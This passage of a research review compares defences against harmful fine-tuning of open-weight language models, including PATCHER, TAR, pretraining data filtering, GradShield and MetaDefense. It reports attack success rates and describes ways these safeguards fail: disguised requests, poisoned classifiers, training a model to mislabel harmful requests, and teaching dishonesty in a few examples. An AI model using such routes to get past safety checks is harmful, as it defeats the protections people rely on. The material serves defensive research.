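Those experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. The attacker fine-tuned all the model's weights for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 maths problems. The table compares PATCHER with ordinary safety fine-tuning after attacks with three harmful datasets. It gives the percentage of fully harmful answers on AdvBench and on HEx-PHI, another set of harmful requests.

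| Source of the attacker's harmful data | AdvBench, ordinary | AdvBench, PATCHER | HEx-PHI, ordinary | HEx-PHI, PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 56.0 | 18.2 | 58.6 | 26.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4 | 37.1 | 66.6 | 47.8 |
| Toxic-DPO | 76.1 | 71.4 | 71.1 | 57.3 |

PATCHER's simulated attacks used other examples from BeaverTails, and the method gave the most protection against attackers who used that source. With Toxic-DPO, the AdvBench difference of about 5 points is within the variation between the five runs. A real attacker chooses the data, so the bottom row is a better guide than the top one to how well PATCHER would resist a determined attacker.

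Even the results in the top row depend on who judges the answers. Averaged over AdvBench, HEx-PHI and a third set of requests, the main judge, a language model, rated 51% of answers harmful with ordinary safety fine-tuning and 21% with PATCHER. Four other language models judging the same attack rated 14% to 22% harmful with ordinary fine-tuning and 10% to 17% with PATCHER, which reduced PATCHER's lead from 30 points to between 3 and 6. A student who labelled a sample of answers by hand broadly agreed with the main judge, which gives some support to the larger figure. PATCHER did better under every judge, but the size of its benefit is uncertain.

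In the same experiments, TAR did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, with 91.2% harmful answers on AdvBench after the BeaverTails attack. This is weak evidence against TAR, because the researchers gave its safety term a weight of 4.0. Tamirisa and colleagues had used that weight for restricting knowledge, but 0.1 for refusals. On Llama-3-8B, where the researchers used the TAR model that its developers had released, 80.8% of answers were harmful, compared with 90.7% for ordinary fine-tuning and 56.4% for PATCHER.

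PATCHER answers some of Qi and colleagues' criticisms. Its developers repeated the main attacks with five random seeds and changed the optimizer, learning rate, batch size and order of the data. They also reported that it was weak at five times the usual learning rate, where it allowed harmful answers 64.4% of the time, averaged over the three sets of requests, compared with 79.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. With LoRA at that rate, the figures were 61.0% and 67.5%.

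No one seems to have run the continued-training test on PATCHER. It appeared after Zloczower and colleagues' experiment, and Nguyen and colleagues did not include it in theirs. Its developers did vary the number of attack steps and found that its lead over other defences persisted, but they used only a small, mostly harmless dataset. Their standard attack shows the model harmful examples about 1,600 times, counting repeats, compared with 27,000 times in Zloczower and colleagues' attack. PATCHER's protection also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew, so the small dataset probably makes it look stronger than it is. A fair test would run the longer, wholly harmful attack on PATCHER and on an undefended copy, with several seeds and learning rates. Kuo and colleagues found that resistance to fine-tuning does not imply resistance to other attacks on open weights, so even a model that passed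 might not be safe to release.

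## Filtering pretraining data and screening fine-tuning

Tamper-resistant training often leaves unwanted knowledge in a model but is meant to make it hard to recover. A developer can instead keep the knowledge out by removing the relevant text from the pretraining data. A company that runs fine-tuning on its own servers can also inspect a customer's data and test the resulting model before anyone uses it.

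### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues pretrained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text. They filtered out documents related to biological weapons for some models but not others. The filter first searches every document for technical terms that are common in papers on the subject but rare elsewhere. About 8.4% of the pretraining documents contained at least two of these terms. A small classifier then checks those documents and returns the ones it labels harmless, such as ordinary biology, to the training data. Building and running the filter took less than 1% as much compute as training the model.

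The researchers tested the models on biology questions from WMDP, the benchmark that Tamirisa and colleagues used for TAR. In the multiple-choice version, they dropped the 32% of questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone. In a harder version, the models rated each answer without seeing the others. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and guessing would score 25 on either version. The last column averages four tests of general ability.

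| Filter | Dangerous biology, multiple choice | Dangerous biology, harder version | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| First stage only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| First stage only, then both stages for the last 50 billion tokens | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |

All three filters lowered scores on the harder test to about chance, with little or no loss of general ability. The filtered models still scored about ten points above chance on multiple choice, perhaps because some of the remaining questions also contain clues to their answers.

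O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on scientific papers about the filtered subject, for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models showed substantial resistance to learning it throughout. The researchers also compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity on harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles soon undid circuit breaking, as harmless text had undone much of TAR's protection, but it did not raise the filtered models' scores.

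The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much fine-tuning. They expect good training data to be the greater obstacle for an attacker, since WMDP's developers spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and questions. They also tried adding deliberately false papers on the subject to the last phase of training, but this gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the models' scores.

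### How long the ignorance lasts

A later experiment found that a filtered model can catch up much faster by another measure. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and removed the most medical fifth of the pretraining text. They then fine-tuned the model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. For a model with about 1 billion parameters, this took 100,000 tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues' attack used about 3,000 times as many.

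One study measures how well a model predicts the next word of a medical paper, which depends partly on vocabulary and style that a model can learn quickly. The other uses the WMDP questions, which require particular facts. The models also differ in size, and medicine is a broad subject, so the smaller model probably learned a good deal about it from the text left after filtering. Neither study separates these explanations, but how long a filter's protection lasts depends on what the attacker wants to recover.

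Glarou and Jaggi's own method, DETER, filters the data and, after every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. The attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone, though still only the equivalent of a few hundred scientific papers. Applying an unlearning method to the filtered model after pretraining raised the requirement only to 150,000 tokens. DETER's advantage over filtering alone grew with model size, from 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. DETER also did some damage to the model's performance in biology, a neighbouring subject, where the loss on test questions was 0.59 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.44 for filtering alone.

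Filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents can also help. A document filter has to keep or discard an entire article, even if only one sentence is medical. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested token filtering in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, the equivalent fraction was only about one-thirtieth. Both methods became more effective as the models grew.

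Some developers of biological models already rely on filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. Other researchers improved some of the model's potentially dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on the missing genomes. They had no unfiltered version for comparison, so it isn't clear how much protection the filter had given.

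A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the summary. The researchers point out that someone who can find the right passage can also read it without the model's help. A company that hosts a filtered model could use this property by giving only trusted users access to a database of sensitive material.

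### Why ignorance does not protect honesty

Suppose a filter keeps the answers to 10,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions out of a model's pretraining data. An attacker who wants to restore them has to supply all 10,000. But if the model already knows the answers, an attacker can make it lie about them by teaching it only one rule, which is to reverse each answer. Removing the facts can't prevent this without also removing the model's ability to answer the questions truthfully.

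Refusals are similar, which is why ten examples could remove most of them from GPT-3.5. A model with no knowledge of biological weapons could still learn to deceive its users, insert advertisements or help with fraud.

O'Brien and colleagues draw the same distinction between knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, and propensities, such as a tendency to comply with harmful requests. They tested it on two 1.7-billion-parameter chat models from another team, one of which was trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. The filtered model resisted harmful fine-tuning only slightly better than the unfiltered one and was much more vulnerable to harmful examples in the prompt. Both models were small, so these results are limited evidence about larger ones.

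One possible reason is that a model needs some experience of harmful text to learn to reject it, though this does not seem to apply to specialised knowledge. When Rathi and Radford trained models to refuse medical questions, those pretrained with token filtering learned to refuse better than the one pretrained without it. Evidently, a model can know little about a subject and still learn to recognise and refuse questions about it.

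*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that models may pick up tendencies from what people write about AI in pretraining text, including fiction and research on deceptive systems. A developer might improve a model's starting values by changing that text. This would not make the values hard to alter later, because an attacker can demonstrate dishonesty in a few examples without restoring the removed documents.

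### Scoring a customer's training examples

A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can remove harmful examples before training, limit how training changes the weights, and test the model before releasing it to the customer. The loss that protects the first few tokens of an answer is one way to limit changes to the weights. GradShield (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines removing harmful examples with testing the model before release.

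GradShield scores a training example by estimating whether learning from it would make the model less safe:

harmfulness score = g(∇L) · ∇S

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss on the example, and g stands for the adjustments the optimizer makes to that gradient. S is a simple measure of safety on one harmful request, equal to the model's score for starting its answer with "I", as most refusals do, minus its score for starting with "Sure". The gradient ∇S points towards weights that make a refusal more likely.

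Fine-tuning moves the weights in the opposite direction to g(∇L), so a positive score means that the example pushes the model away from refusing. Suppose a model has two weights and ∇S is (2, 1). An example with g(∇L) = (1, 1) scores 3, so a small step of size η lowers S by about 3η. An example with g(∇L) = (−1, 2) scores 0 and has almost no effect on refusals. The score doesn't depend on whether the text looks harmful. Hu and colleagues prove that, when the steps are small, the score averaged over fine-tuning approximates how much safer the model would be if the provider left the example out. To save compute, they calculate the score only once, using the original weights.

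The provider first fine-tunes on all the data and runs a full safety test. If the model passes, no filtering is needed. If it fails, GradShield scores every example, removes those above a threshold and fine-tunes the original model again on the rest. It sets the threshold from the distribution of scores in the customer's data and adjusts it if the new model is still unsafe or has become worse at the customer's task.

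In the main experiments, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples. The table gives the attack success rate (%) for two kinds of harmful data. The examples in the second column contain nothing openly harmful but still weaken the model's refusals.

| Defence | Openly harmful examples | Harmless-looking examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 75 |
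| OpenAI's moderation filter | 75 | 29 |
| Llama Guard, a safety classifier | 7 | 53 |
| Safety examples mixed into the data | 93 | 8 |
| GradShield | 1 | 1 |

Filters that look for harmful content did poorly on at least one of two kinds of data, whereas GradShield did well on both. On a third, milder dataset, GradShield reduced the attack success rate from 16% to 6%, but mixing in safety examples reduced it to zero.

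The defence had little effect on ordinary tasks. Dialogue summaries were as good as without it, and scores on four other tasks ranged from 4 points better (school maths) to 3 points worse (easy science questions). In the undefended runs, the model also learned from the harmful examples, which may explain why removing them sometimes improved scores.

Scoring the data takes about as long as one training pass, which Hu and colleagues count as a 25% increase for a typical job of four passes. But if the first model fails the safety test, the provider has to repeat the fine-tuning, so the job can take about nine passes instead of four. Datasets with more harmful examples need more rounds of filtering. When 90% of the examples were harmful, the attack success rate was still 95% after one round and 25% after two.

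GradShield depends on its measures of safety. Hu and colleagues assume that the full test is reliable, and they exclude backdoors. GradShield scores each example more narrowly, using only the start of an answer to a harmful request. The score might therefore miss examples that lead to harmful help later in an answer, as in Tian's experiment. It also cannot directly detect examples that make a model dishonest but leave its refusals intact.

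### Checking requests and answers

A provider that also hosts the fine-tuned model can check the model's answers as it generates them. In *MetaDefense*, Jiang and Pan (2025) observe that a safety-trained model still represents harmful and ordinary requests differently when an attacker disguises the harmful ones, and they use this difference to stop answers to harmful requests. Cao and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuned models can still distinguish harmful requests that they no longer refuse.

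Before offering the model for fine-tuning, the provider trains it to label requests and partial answers as "harmful" or "harmless". After the customer has fine-tuned it, the provider's software asks the model to label each new request and returns a refusal if "harmful" is the likelier label. Otherwise the model begins to answer, and the software pauses it from time to time to label what it has written so far. The number of tokens before the next check is:

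k = 32 × (probability of "harmless")

A model writes about 30 tokens before the next check if it gives "harmless" a probability of 0.95, and 19 if the probability is 0.6. The software stops the answer if a check finds it harmful.

Jiang and Pan fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on sets of 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful. The rest came from one of three ordinary tasks: classifying film reviews, classifying news stories, and school maths. The attackers either made harmful requests directly or used one of three disguises that were not in the model's safety training. The table gives percentages averaged across the ordinary tasks. The last two columns are also averaged across the disguises. Booster is one of the look-ahead defences.

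| Defence | Harmful answers, direct requests | Harmful answers, disguised requests | Accuracy on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 38.8 | 65.8 | 65.2 |
| Booster | 3.5 | 56.1 | 65.1 |
| Booster and Llama Guard | 2.6 | 26.3 | 65.1 |
| MetaDefense | 1.0 | 4.3 | 64.2 |
| Separate classifier | 0.1 | 0.5 | 66.1 |

MetaDefense lowers accuracy on ordinary tasks by about one point. Most of its protection comes from the first check, which by itself reduced harmful answers to direct requests to 1.4%. Checking only the partial answers left the rate at 25.1%. On two smaller chat models, MetaDefense was weaker against some disguised requests, with harmful-answer rates of up to 11.1%.

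A separate classifier was more accurate, but running a second language model doubled the memory needed from 26.3 to 52.6 gigabytes. MetaDefense hardly slowed the maths answers. It handled harmful requests in 0.56 seconds on average, compared with 4.77 seconds after ordinary safety training, because it usually stopped before writing an answer.

Its first check wrongly flagged at most 1.4% of ordinary requests. But these were film reviews, news stories and maths problems, which rarely sound dangerous, so the rate is a poor guide to how often the check would block a legitimate question about poisons. The check also relies on the same weights that the customer's data changes, so an attacker could try to train the model to label harmful requests as harmless. The attackers in the main experiments disguised their requests but did not try this.

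### What data screening can miss

Data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a model, as Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* with a small research model. Safety classifiers are trained models too, and *Rapid Poison* (2026) shows that an attacker can poison them.

Scoring examples one at a time can also miss their combined effect, as in Clarke and colleagues' dilution experiments. So a provider still needs to test the fine-tuned model for honesty and other behaviour as well as refusals.

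### What each defence requires

Once the weights are public, a provider can no longer inspect people's fine-tuning data, limit changes to the weights, or block a model that fails a safety test. It also loses MetaDefense's checks, because whoever runs the model can leave out the software that requests the labels. These methods can't restrain someone who wants a harmful model, but an honest user can still apply any of them. For example, a company could use them to protect its own model from a dataset it bought.

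| Defence | What the defender must control | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering or suppression during pretraining | Pretraining | Still works until someone supplies the missing knowledge |
| Tamper-resistant training | The model before release | Still works, but further training can wear it down |
| GradShield, limits on weight changes, inoculation prompting, robust preference learning | Fine-tuning | Works only for users who choose to apply it |
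| MetaDefense | Safety training before fine-tuning, and the software that runs the model | Works only if the person running the model keeps the checks |
| Safety tests and backdoor scanners | Nothing beyond access to the finished model | Anyone can use them, but they can't stop an attacker |

Controlling pretraining is the hardest requirement to meet. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that curating data takes large datasets, a lot of compute and access to the training process, whereas anyone who runs a model can filter its inputs and outputs. Few organisations can pretrain a large model, so most users have to rely on the developer's filter. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies had reported filtering harmful text, but none had said exactly what they removed or how they tested the result.

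A user who has the finished model but not its training data can still test its behaviour for signs of tampering. *ToxScreen* (2026) is a benchmark for methods of doing this. It contains about 800 models with planted backdoors, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and scores each method on whether it recovers the trigger. Some of the poisoned models also had unusual scores on tests of truthfulness, so a user who can't find a trigger might still notice that something is wrong.
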